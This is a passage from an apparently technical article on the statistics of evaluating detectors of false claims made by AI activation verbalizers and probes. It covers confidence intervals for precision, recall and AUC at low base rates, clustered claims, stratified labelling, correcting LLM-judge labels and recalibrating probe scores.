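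The data are consistent with a precision anywhere from about 5.5% to 100% at a base rate of 1%. This is compatible with the interval of 87 to 100%, which applies to the stories themselves, where 61% of these claims were false. A false-positive rate of 0.64% would produce about three false alarms among the 467 true claims, and with 27 correct flags the precision would be 90%, which is within that interval. The 5.5% figure assumes that the measured recall is exact. If recall were at Wilson's lower limit of 2.5%, precision would be about 4%, although recall and the false-positive rate would both have to be near their limits.

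The rule can also be used to work out how large a test needs to be. For at least half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, a detector with 3.7% recall needs a false-positive rate below about 0.037%. Demonstrating that would take roughly 8,100 true claims with no false alarms. A detector with 90% recall could have a false-positive rate of about 0.9%, which would take about 330 true claims to demonstrate. A detector that catches few false claims therefore needs a much larger test to show that its flags are trustworthy.

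None of the RECAP model's 1,200 claims about names, places and objects were false, so the detector's recall on them is undefined, and no interval method can estimate it. A Bayesian interval that starts with all values of recall equally likely would run from 2.5 to 97.5%, the same as before the test. The test does limit two other rates if the claims were independent: the share of such claims that are false and the detector's false-positive rate are both probably below 3/1,200, or 0.25%.

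### The standard error of an AUC

An AUC compares every false claim with every true one. With 20 false and 1,980 true claims there are 39,600 pairs, but they provide far less information than 39,600 independent observations would, because each false claim appears in 1,980 of them.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, gave a formula that takes the shared claims into account. With *A* for the AUC, *n*₁ for the number of false claims and *n*₀ for the number of true ones,

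SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random false claims both score higher than a random true claim, and *Q*₂ is the chance that a random false claim scores higher than two random true claims. The formula approximates them as *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

For an AUC of 0.95, *Q*₁ is 0.9048, *Q*₂ is 0.9256 and *A*² is 0.9025. With 20 false and 1,980 true claims, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.05, 0.04 and 45.80. Dividing their sum by 39,600 (20 × 1,980) gives 0.00116. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.034.

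Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the last term, which is roughly (*Q*₂ − *A*²)/*n*₁ after the division. The number of true claims has nearly cancelled out. Adding another 18,000 true claims would leave the standard error at 0.034, whereas more false claims would reduce it quickly:

| False claims | True claims | Standard error of an AUC of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,980 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.011 |
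| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005 |

The simple interval, 0.95 ± 1.96 × 0.034, runs from 0.88 to 1.02, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Calculating the interval for log(*A*/(1 − *A*)) and converting back gives about 0.82 to 0.99, so the detector could be anything from mediocre to excellent.

Published probe results often come from small test sets. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors of false answers on six collections, most with about 500 items, and held out 20% of each for testing. Its bootstrap intervals have an average half-width of 0.024, and it marks a detector as suspect if the detector's AUC is within 0.05 of that of a baseline that uses only the answers' wording. For an AUC of 0.91 measured on 50 false and 50 true held-out answers, the formula gives a half-width of about 0.06, so a margin of 0.05 looks small for a test of this size. The reported average may be lower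 because many scores in the study are near-perfect, and such scores have narrower intervals. At a base rate of 1%, a random test set of 100 claims would contain about one false claim.

### When the formula misjudges the spread

The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the same standard error for all detectors with the same AUC and the same numbers of true and false claims, but their actual standard errors can be very different. The AUC is the average, over all false claims, of the share of true claims that score lower, and its uncertainty depends mostly on how much this share varies from one false claim to another.

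The invented detectors A and B from the discussion of AUC both have an AUC of 0.95, but with 20 false and 1,980 true claims, the standard error is about 0.039 for A and only about 0.005 for B. Detector A ranks 90% of false claims above every true claim and the rest no better than chance, so the share of true claims ranked below a false claim varies widely from one false claim to another. Detector B ranks every false claim below the same 5% of true claims, so that share is always 95%.

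*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) estimates the variation in AUC from the scores themselves, without assuming a distribution. Its estimates are correct on average for detectors A and B, but they can't make up for false claims that are missing from the sample. Detector A scores one false claim in ten badly. There is a 12% chance that a sample of 20 false claims contains none of these, and the method would then report an AUC of 1 with a standard error of zero. The bootstrap fails on 27 correct flags for the same reason.

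The main use of DeLong's method is comparing two detectors on the same claims. A false claim that one detector ranks badly will often be hard for the other too, so the two AUCs tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. If *r* is the correlation between them, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂

An earlier paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), used a table to find *r*, assuming normally distributed scores. DeLong's test estimates *r* from the data.

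Suppose two detectors have AUCs of 0.95 and 0.93 on our 20 false and 1,980 true claims. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, their standard errors are 0.034 and 0.040. The standard error of the difference is 0.052 if we ignore the pairing, and 0.024 if we account for it with *r* = 0.8. The difference of 0.02 is less than even the smaller standard error, so 20 false claims aren't enough to show which detector is better.

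### Intervals for AUPRC

The uncertainty of AUPRC similarly depends on the number of false claims. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, recommend two simple intervals. One uses the normal formula for a proportion, with the AUPRC as *p̂* and the number of false claims as *n*. The other makes the same calculation on the scale log(*p̂*/(1 − *p̂*)), which keeps its limits between 0 and 1. They prefer both to intervals based on the variation between the parts of a ten-fold cross-validation, the more common method in machine learning. They report that the differences between the methods are largest when one class is rare.

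For an AUPRC of 0.60 measured with 20 false claims, the first interval is 0.39 to 0.81 and the second is 0.38 to 0.79. Neither formula uses the number of true claims. In Boyd and colleagues' simulations, most ways of calculating AUPRC tended to overestimate it when the sample had only about ten positive cases, so an estimate based on that few false claims may be biased upward as well as imprecise.

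F1 has no simple exact interval either. Bowyer and colleagues model the four counts of correct and incorrect verdicts together, draw many plausible sets of underlying rates from a Bayesian posterior, and calculate F1 for each set. The spread of these F1 values gives the interval. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true F1 about as often as intended, while bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely. The same draws can give an interval for precision.

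### Moving precision to another base rate

An evaluator often measures recall *R* and the false-positive rate *F* on one set of claims and wants to know the precision at another base rate π. The odds that a flag is correct are π/(1 − π) × *R*/*F*, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

log odds of precision = log(π/(1 − π)) + log *R* − log *F*

If π is known, only *R* and *F* are uncertain. They are estimated from different claims, so if the claims are independent, the variances of log *R* and log *F* add.

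The delta method gives each variance approximately. A small error in *R* changes log *R* by that error divided by *R*, so the variance of log *R* is the variance of *R* divided by *R*². If the detector flags *a* of *n*₁ false claims, this is

[*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*₁] / *R*² = 1/*a* − 1/*n*₁

Likewise, if it flags *b* of *n*₀ true claims, the variance of log *F* is 1/*b* − 1/*n*₀. For the invented test with 18 of 20 false claims and 99 of 1,980 true claims flagged, and a known base rate of 1%, the calculation goes as follows:

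1. *R*/*F* is 18, as in the ten-thousand-claim example, so the odds that a flag is correct are 18/99 = 0.182 and precision is 15.4%.
2. The variance of log *R* is 1/18 − 1/20 = 0.0056, and the variance of log *F* is 1/99 − 1/1,980 = 0.0096.
3. The standard error is √0.0152 = 0.123, and 1.96 times that is 0.241.
4. Multiplying and dividing the odds by e^0.241 gives limits of 0.143 and 0.231.
5. Converting the odds back to precision gives an interval of about 12.5 to 18.8%.

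The interval for precision is surprisingly narrow for a test with 20 false claims. Recall is probably between 70 and 97%, but precision doesn't change much across that range. The 99 false alarms contribute more of the variance than the 18 correct flags do.

The interval is also narrow because the calculation takes the base rate of 1% as known. The sample happens to have that base rate too, so dividing its 18 correct flags by its 117 total flags gives the same precision, 15.4%. The Wilson interval for this direct calculation is wider, from 10 to 23%, because it allows for the chance that a random sample of 2,000 contained unusually many or few false claims. If the true base rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2%, precision could range from 8 to 27%, before allowing for sampling error in *R* and *F*. A more precise estimate of the base rate would therefore often be more useful than a larger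 test of the detector.

The formula fails if the detector flags no false claims or no true ones, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This happens with Dingeto's 27 flags, but the rule of three still gives a lower limit.

### Claims from the same explanation

Every interval so far assumes that claims are independent, but false claims tend to cluster in the same explanations. False alarms can cluster too, because a probe that misreads an activation may wrongly flag several claims about it. Twenty claims from the same explanation therefore provide less information than twenty from different explanations.

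Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each explanation contributes *m* claims and the correlation between two outcomes in the same explanation is ρ,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The design effect is the variance divided by what it would be if the claims were independent. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 20 claims per explanation and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between claims in the same explanation, the design effect is 2.9, so 1,980 claims are equivalent to about 680 independent ones.

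For recall, *m* is the number of false claims per explanation, and for the false-positive rate it is the number of true ones. Suppose our 1,980 true claims come from 99 explanations with 20 each and ρ = 0.1, and the 20 false claims come from five explanations with four each and ρ = 0.5. The design effects are then 2.9 for the false-positive rate and 2.5 for recall, and the interval for precision at a 1% base rate widens from 12.5–18.8% to about 11–21%.

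In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of drawing many problems from few sources in real evaluations. One evaluation used school maths problems generated from templates by filling in different names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score between samples was 2.7 percentage points. With 10 versions each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% interval, which treats all problems as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

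Evaluators can account for dependence between claims in the same explanation by using a bootstrap that draws whole explanations with replacement, rather than single claims. They keep all the claims in each explanation drawn and recalculate the metric for each resample. This also captures any link between missed false claims and false alarms in the same explanation, which separate design effects for recall and the false-positive rate leave out.

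Resampling whole groups works badly when there are few of them. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, resampling whole templates raised the share of intervals containing the true score from 51% to 85%, still short of 95%. In another of Qiu's tests, on samples of 40 programming tasks from a few software projects, resampling whole projects gave intervals that contained the true score 82% of the time with four projects, 53% with two and never with one. With one project, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has no width.

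With few groups, it is better to estimate ρ from earlier data and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For simple success rates, 93 to 98% of Qiu's intervals contained the true score after this correction, even with a single project. The correction was less reliable for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions and found that, in small samples, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave intervals of the right width. When false claims are rare, the number of groups that matters is the number of explanations that contain a false claim, which may be far smaller than the number of explanations in the test.

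Accounting for clustering made almost no difference to the uncertainty interval in Dingeto's main audit of Pythia-160M. Of the verbalizer's 252 claims about words, 44.4% were true. The Wilson interval was 38.4 to 50.6%, and resampling whole activations gave 38.5 to 50.6%. At most two of these claims shared an activation, so there was little dependence between claims.

The story test differs in that it took three claims, about names, places and objects, from each of 400 activations, so the 27 flags could come from as few as nine activations. If flags on the same activation were always right or wrong together, they would amount to nine correct results out of nine, and the exact interval would start at 66% instead of 87%. The correct lower limit is probably much nearer 87%, because most of the detector's verdicts seem to have concerned names, and each story has only one. The 467 true claims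 must come from at least 156 activations, so in the worst case the upper limit on the false-positive rate rises from 0.64% to 1.9%. For the RECAP model, it would rise from 0.25% to 0.75%.

When a test takes several activations from each document, evaluators should resample whole documents rather than individual explanations. In Dingeto's study of the released Qwen verbalizer, one check scored each probe against the activation in the next row of the dataset, which should have produced chance results. It scored above chance because neighbouring rows often came from the same document and encoded the same facts. Comparing rows half the dataset apart removed the problem.

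All 27 flags came from one training run, so resampling the stories can't show how much precision would vary if Dingeto trained the model again. He did repeat the Pythia audit on three separately trained RECAP models, and 44.4%, 45.5% and 44.3% of their claims were true.

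## How can recall be measured when a sample holds few false claims?

When one claim in a hundred is false, finding 100 false claims requires labeling about 10,000 claims. At two minutes per claim, that is about eight weeks of full-time work. Even then, if a detector catches 90 of the 100, Wilson's interval for its recall runs from 83 to 94%.

Labelling only the flagged claims requires far fewer labels than labelling every claim, but it measures precision, not recall. In the ten-thousand-claim example, it means labelling 585 claims, of which 90 are false. Recall is 90 divided by the sum of 90 and the number of false claims the detector missed. That number is unknown because every miss is among the 9,415 claims that nobody checked, and the labels would be the same whether there were 10 misses or 900.

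Checking a small random sample of unflagged claims gives a poor estimate of recall. The example has 10 misses, so a random sample of 200 unflagged claims will contain none of them about 81% of the time. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the unflagged claims could still be false. That is about 141 misses, so recall could be as low as 90/231, or 39%. If the sample contains one miss, the estimate is 47 misses in total and a recall of 66%. The true recall is 90%, and a sample of this size can hardly ever give an estimate near it.

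### Sampling by score band

A better plan uses the scores to decide which claims people read. The evaluator sorts all the claims into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and gives each labelled claim a weight equal to the number of claims it represents. If band *h* has *N_h* claims and the evaluator labels *n_h* of them, the weight is *w* = *N_h*/*n_h*. With *y* = 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one,

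recall = Σ_flagged *w y* / Σ_all *w y*

Replacing *y* with 1 − *y* gives the false-positive rate. Here is one possible result for the ten-thousand-claim example, with 1,630 labels:

| Band | Claims | Labelled | False among labelled | Weight | Estimated false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 585 | 195 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 500 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Lowest scores | 8,415 | 935 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

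The estimate of recall is 90/98, or 92%. Suppose the lowest band contains the other two false claims. If the sample had included one of them, that claim would have counted as nine, and the estimate would have been 84%. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for 1,630 claims drawn at random from the whole set. A random sample would need about 3,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

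*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for estimating how many rule-breaking comments a platform misses. It notes that a poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but can't bias it, because a person makes the final decision on each sampled comment. Recall can still be slightly biased in small samples because it is a ratio of two estimates. The paper also says that bands with very few violations need few labels. That advice is risky for measuring recall when false claims are rare. In the example, the lowest band contains only two false claims but accounts for over 60% of the variance because it is so large.

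The gain can be larger than in this example. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated an imbalanced classification task with a true recall of 0.95. Over 1,000 repetitions, drawing 60 cases from each of ten bands instead of sampling at random reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

There is less agreement on how to divide the labels between bands. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared several schemes for estimating averages, such as the share of answers that the cited evidence supports, using three collections of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. They recommend starting with the simplest scheme, which samples each band in proportion to its size. Proportional sampling would help little with recall in the ten-thousand-claim example. It would put only 95 of the 1,630 labels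 in the flagged band and 1,372 in the lowest, and the standard error would be 6.7 points, almost the same as without bands.

The classical rule for unequal allocation gives each band a number of labels proportional to

*N_h* × √(*p_h*(1 − *p_h*)) × *c_h*

where *p_h* is the share of the band's claims that are false. For recall *R*, *c_h* is 1 − *R* in the flagged band and *R* in the others, so at 90% recall an error in the number of misses matters nine times as much as an equal error in the number of catches. The rule gives about 160, 600 and 870 labels, close to the division in the table.

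Evaluators don't know *p_h* in advance, so they sometimes label a small pilot sample first and use it to allocate the remaining labels. This approach can fail badly when false claims are rare. A pilot of 100 claims from the lowest band would contain no false claims 98% of the time, and the rule would then assign that band no further labels. The evaluator therefore needs to set a minimum number of labels for every band.

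Liu and colleagues found a related problem. Unequal allocation sometimes increased the error because people's judgments varied in some bands despite confident scores. Moderating the pilot's allocation helped for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight set-ups with preference data. When they pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time.

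Evaluators can also let each claim's chance of selection rise smoothly with its score, instead of using bands, and weight each selected claim by one divided by that chance. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) develops this approach for rare categories and very small labelling budgets, and *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines it with bands. Very small selection chances are risky because a false claim with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection counts as a thousand false claims if it is selected.

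### Weighting instead of discarding

Some evaluators have the opposite problem, a test set with plenty of false claims that doesn't resemble the data on which they will use the detector. They can imitate a low base rate by discarding most of the false claims, as Abbasi and colleagues did with hijacked sessions in an earlier version of their study of hijacked agents. With 825 harmless sessions, a test set with a 2% attack rate can include only about 17 of the 831 hijacked ones.

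The October 2026 version instead keeps every session and weights them so that the hijacked sessions together count for 2% of the total and the harmless ones for 98%. For the logistic regression at a 2% attack rate, the interval from subsampling was 2.46 times as wide as the interval from weighting. That comparison covers one detector at one rate, but the reason applies generally, because the precision of a recall estimate depends on how many positive cases the test contains, and subsampling discards most of them.

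### Planting false claims

Evaluators can also create false claims by taking claims that people have confirmed as true and changing one fact in each. They then run the detector on the edited claims. A thousand edited claims are enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about two percentage points. Running the detector on the unedited claims gives the false-positive rate, but calculating precision also requires a separate estimate of the base rate.

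Inserting false claims is easy with a discrepancy detector, because editing the explanation leaves the activation unchanged and the same probe readings can be used for both versions. With a truth probe, the model has to process the edited text, and the probe then reads activations from a mistake that someone inserted rather than one the model made. Inserted mistakes might be easier or harder to detect.

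Each edit must also change only the intended claim. Dingeto tried two language models as editors of the Qwen verbalizer's explanations. One met this requirement in 68.4% of cases and the other in 99.3%. The first model's oversized edits caused the sevenfold inflation of reconstruction effects described earlier. An earlier version of one experiment used labels made before this check. About a third of those labels turned out to be contaminated, and Dingeto withdrew the figures based on them.

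Those figures concern reconstruction, but oversized edits would probably inflate a detector's recall too, because they contain more wrong text to find. If 68.4% of the edits are clean, and the detector catches 60% of those and all of the oversized ones, its measured recall would be 73%. Someone should therefore compare each edit with the original, and reject it if it changes anything besides the intended claim or if the new claim happens to be true.

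Even clean edits vary in difficulty. Dingeto's tests on Pythia-160M make it possible to compare planted false claims with ones that the verbalizer made by itself. The figures are AUCs for the probe, on the model trained with RECAP to keep certain words readable and on a control model:

| False claims | RECAP model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the verbalizer | 0.965 | 0.823 |
| Planted, random false words | 0.993 | 0.729 |
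| Planted, harder edits | 0.952 | 0.508 |

On the RECAP model, random false words were easier to detect than natural errors, and the harder edits were slightly more difficult to detect. At a threshold that gives 90% precision, recall was 99% for the random words and 86% for the harder edits. On the control model, both kinds of planted claim were harder to detect than natural errors. The tests with planted claims used a different set of true words, which may explain part of the differences. Still, testing on planted claims could evidently have overstated or understated the probe's performance, depending on the model and the edits.

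Planted claims are therefore good evidence about whether a detector can catch a particular kind of error, but weaker evidence about its recall in use. An evaluator can improve the planted claims by matching their mix of names, dates and themes to that of natural false claims, and by reporting results for easy and hard edits separately. The evaluator still needs a modest number of natural false claims to check the result, and should find them without using the detector's own flags.

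### When the judge makes mistakes

A language model used as a judge could label all 10,000 claims cheaply. Its accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that it labels false, and specificity is the share of true claims that it labels true. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%:

| | Judge labels false | Judge labels true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
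| False claims | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| True claims | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 (32%) of the 293 claims that the judge labels false are actually false. The base-rate problem affects the judge's labels too, because true claims are so common that the ones it mislabels as false outnumber the false claims it catches.

When the judge labels true claims as false, it distorts measured recall far more than measured precision. Suppose the judge labels 293 claims false, of which 95 are false and 198 are true. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the example detector flags 90% of the 95 and 5% of the 198, about 95 in all. Its measured recall is then about a third, although its true recall is 90%. Its measured precision is 16.3%, close to the true 15.4%. An AUC of 0.98 would be measured as about 0.66, because two thirds of the claims the judge labels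 false are ordinary true claims.

Mistakes that the judge and the detector share distort the results in the other direction. If all 198 of the judge's mistaken labels fell on claims that the detector had also flagged by mistake, measured recall would be 97% and measured precision 48%. This could happen if both tend to mark claims about obscure people as false. In Huang and colleagues' study of economic announcements, false detections similarly made one measure of the market's reaction look stronger and another look weaker. They knew this only because they had an official calendar, and someone who has only the judge's labels can't tell which way the error goes.

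### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, the evaluator can work backwards from its labels to the base rate. The judge labels a share *p* of the claims false, made up of correct and mistaken labels:

*p* = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the base rate π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology:

π = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

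For the judge above, *p* is 2.93%, so π = (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1)/0.93 = 1%, which is correct. The same formula gives recall if the evaluator applies it separately to flagged and unflagged claims. The judge labels about 16.3% of the flagged claims false and 2.1% of the unflagged ones. Correcting these shares gives 90 false claims among the flagged claims and 10 among the unflagged ones.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate, with *n* judge labels, *m*₀ human-labelled true claims and *m*₁ human-labelled false ones. Writing *s* for sensitivity and *t* for specificity, it is

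[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + π² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *t* − 1)²

At a base rate of 1%, the middle term dominates, so the uncertainty in the estimate depends almost entirely on how precisely the evaluator knows the specificity. If people label 1,000 random claims and the judge labels 10,000, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 0 to 2%. Using only the 1,000 human labels gives a narrower Wilson interval of 0.5 to 1.8%.

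Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels used directly. This favourable region is centred on a base rate of 50%. At a base rate of 1%, a judge with 95% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.2% to reach it. None of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots reached the favourable region, although one did on an easier benchmark.

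The correction is almost useless for estimating recall at this base rate. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 97.9% instead of 98%, the estimated number of misses falls from 10 to about zero and recall appears to be 100%. With an assumed specificity of 98.1%, recall appears to be about 82%. Estimating specificity with a standard error of even 0.05 percentage points would require nearly 80,000 human-labelled true claims.

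Published uses of the correction often rely on few labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers make similar points. Its judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, it repeatedly resamples the papers, redraws the judge's error rates and applies the formula, which sensibly accounts for uncertainty in both the sample and the error rates. But 91 out of 94 is consistent with a specificity anywhere from 91% to 99%, so these calibration labels would be too few to estimate a base rate of 1%.

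*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. Its correction failed for one film catalogue, where the specificity estimate depended on only three labelled items and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The paper also notes that its labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels towards it. Hiding the verdict avoids this bias.

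The correction also fails when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the judge's labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero, which is why *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, defines *J* as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and recommends reporting it with an interval for every model under comparison.

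Fiedler is mainly concerned about reusing a judge's error rates. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. An evaluator who measured the judge on one model and applied the result to both could get a badly distorted comparison. On the biology questions, a shared correction gave a confidently negative estimate of a difference in accuracy that was actually positive. The same risk applies to flagged and unflagged claims. If flagged claims are harder to judge, using a single specificity for both groups will bias the estimate of recall.

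### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge differently. People label a random sample of the claims, and the judge labels the whole set, including that sample. If *ȳ* is the share of the sample that people label false, *p*ₛ is the share of the sample that the judge labels false, and *p* is the judge's share for the whole set, then

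estimate = *ȳ* + λ(*p* − *p*ₛ)

The original version sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. Setting λ to 0 would ignore the judge. Suppose people find 10 false claims in a sample of 1,000, and the judge labels 3.3% of the sample false but only 2.93% of the whole set. The sample probably contains a slightly higher share of false claims than the whole set, so with λ = 0.32 the estimate falls from 1% to 0.88%.

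For the judge with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, at a base rate of 1%, the methods compare as follows if the judge labels a very large set:

| Method | Variance relative to human labels alone |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 2.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.3 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.32 | 0.7 |

When λ, the weight PPI++ gives the judge's labels, is 1, the judge's many mistaken labels add more noise than its correct ones remove. With the best λ, 1,000 human labels give an estimate about as tight as 1,400 would without the judge. PPI++ was also more reliable than Rogan–Gladen in Fiedler's simulations, where the coverage of its intervals stayed close to 95% as the judge got worse.

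Lee and colleagues point out that the original method is biased if the human-labelled set has a different base rate from the set under evaluation. This bias matters especially when false claims are rare. If half the claims in the labelled set were false, the estimate for this example would be 4.4% instead of 1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

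Later work, such as *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), combines this method with score bands. The evaluator replaces λ with a separate estimate, *b_h*, for each band, adjusts within each band, and then adds up the results, weighted by band size. Liu and colleagues found that the adjustment adds little once the bands are in place. With ten bands, the best fixed version reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0 to 5.3% in their main tests, because the bands had already captured most of the information in the scores.

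The adjustment helps even less with recall in the ten-thousand-claim example. Fewer than 5% of the unflagged claims that the judge labels false are really false, so even with the best λ, the judge's labels reduce the variance of the estimated number of misses by only about 4%.

### Using the judge to choose what people check

The same judge is much more useful for selecting claims for people to check. It labels 293 of the 10,000 claims false, including 95 of the 100 that are actually false, so people can find almost every false claim by checking about 3% of the total. When the judge labels a true claim false, the person checking it corrects the label, so the mistake only adds some reading time.

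The evaluator still has to sample the claims the judge labels true, or the estimate will leave out the errors the judge misses. Suppose people check 100 of the roughly 490 flagged claims in this group and 1,000 of the roughly 9,200 unflagged ones. With about 1,400 human labels in total, the standard error of recall is about 2 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for the score bands with 1,630 labels.

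That figure assumes that the judge and the detector miss different claims. They may well miss the same ones, such as popular misconceptions that both models have learned as fact. If the detector also missed all five false claims that the judge missed, the standard error would be about 6 points. A judge from a different model family, or one that can look up sources, would make this overlap less likely.

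## How can a probe's score be turned into a probability?

So far, a detector's scores have served only to rank claims or to flag those that score above a threshold. A logistic probe's score lies between 0 and 1, so someone who sees 0.9 beside a claim will probably read it as a 90% chance that the claim is false. That reading is right only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims with scores near 0.9 are false. Most probes are badly calibrated when false claims are rare, because researchers train them on data in which false claims are common.

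### Why researchers balance the training data

A classifier trained to detect very rare cases can get a low loss by always predicting that they are absent. When Dingeto trained Pythia-160M to keep 512 words readable in its activations, the classifiers attached to the model did this, and newly trained probes couldn't detect the words. Weighting the loss so that present and absent words counted equally let new probes reach AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99.

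Balancing can also save work. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset of 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, in which the pair was at war in only 1,042. A record of war adds more information than a record of peace, so the paper recommends collecting all the wars and usually no more than two to five times as many peaceful records. But it assumes that the outcome is already known and that the other variables take a lot of work to collect. With probes, labelling takes a lot of work and collecting activations takes almost none, so there is less reason to discard a true claim once someone has labelled it.

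*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) supports keeping the extra negative examples. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on many negatives instead of a balanced set raised the AUC of the best probes by 0.045 on spam emails and by 0.055 on MASK, which tests whether models lie. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

Balancing can also lower the share of false examples. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, the model gets only 13 to 16% of author lists right, so balancing lowers the share of false ones from about 85% to 50%. A probe's score of 0.5 on an author list should therefore correspond to a probability of roughly 85% that the list is false. In a set where one author list in a hundred is false, the same score should correspond to 1%.

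Class weights have the same effect as resampling. If 1% of the training claims are false and each false claim gets 99 times the weight of a true one, the probe learns to give probabilities for a population in which half the claims are false.

### The base-rate correction

Bayes' rule shows how to move a probability from one base rate to another. Let π_t be the share of false claims in the training data (after any weighting) and π the base rate in use. For a given activation, let *L* be how much more often it occurs among false claims than among true ones. If the probe is calibrated on its training data, its score *p* satisfies

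*p*/(1 − *p*) = π_t/(1 − π_t) × *L*

The correct probability in use, *p*\*, satisfies the same equation with π in place of π_t. Dividing one equation by the other removes *L*. With logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which is the log of the odds, the result is

logit(*p*\*) = logit(*p*) − logit(π_t) + logit(π)

For a score of 0.9 from balanced training and a base rate of 1%, the calculation goes as follows:

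1. The log-odds of 0.9 are log 9, or 2.20.
2. The log-odds of the training rate, 0.5, are 0, so there is nothing to subtract.
3. The log-odds of 1% are −4.60, and adding them gives −2.40.
4. Converting −2.40 back to a probability gives 8.3%.

| Score from balanced training | Probability at a base rate of 10% | Probability at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% |
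| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% |

The correction shifts every claim's log-odds by the same amount, so it leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula for any number of classes. King and Zeng apply it to logistic regression by changing only the constant term *b*, here by subtracting 4.60. They also describe weighting the training claims to match the population instead. With balanced data and a base rate of 1%, each false claim gets a weight of 0.02 and each true claim a weight of 1.98. Weighting uses the data slightly less efficiently, but it can do better in large samples when the true relationship isn't the one logistic regression assumes.

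### When the correction fails

The derivation assumes that *L* is the same in training and in use. Saerens and colleagues state this as a condition that the researcher may choose examples by their class but not by their other features. King and Zeng give the example of a study that breaks this condition by taking liver cancer patients from a hospital and healthy people from the general population. The patients have also sought medical care, and a model can't separate that difference from the cancer.

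A probe's training set can have the same flaw, for example if its false claims are mostly about obscure people. If true claims then score 0.9 three times as often in use as they did in training, *L* falls from 9 to 3, and the correct probability at a base rate of 1% is about 3% instead of 8%. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats these changes as shifts between subclasses, such as names and themes among true claims. If evaluators know each claim's type, they can estimate a base rate and apply the correction separately for each type.

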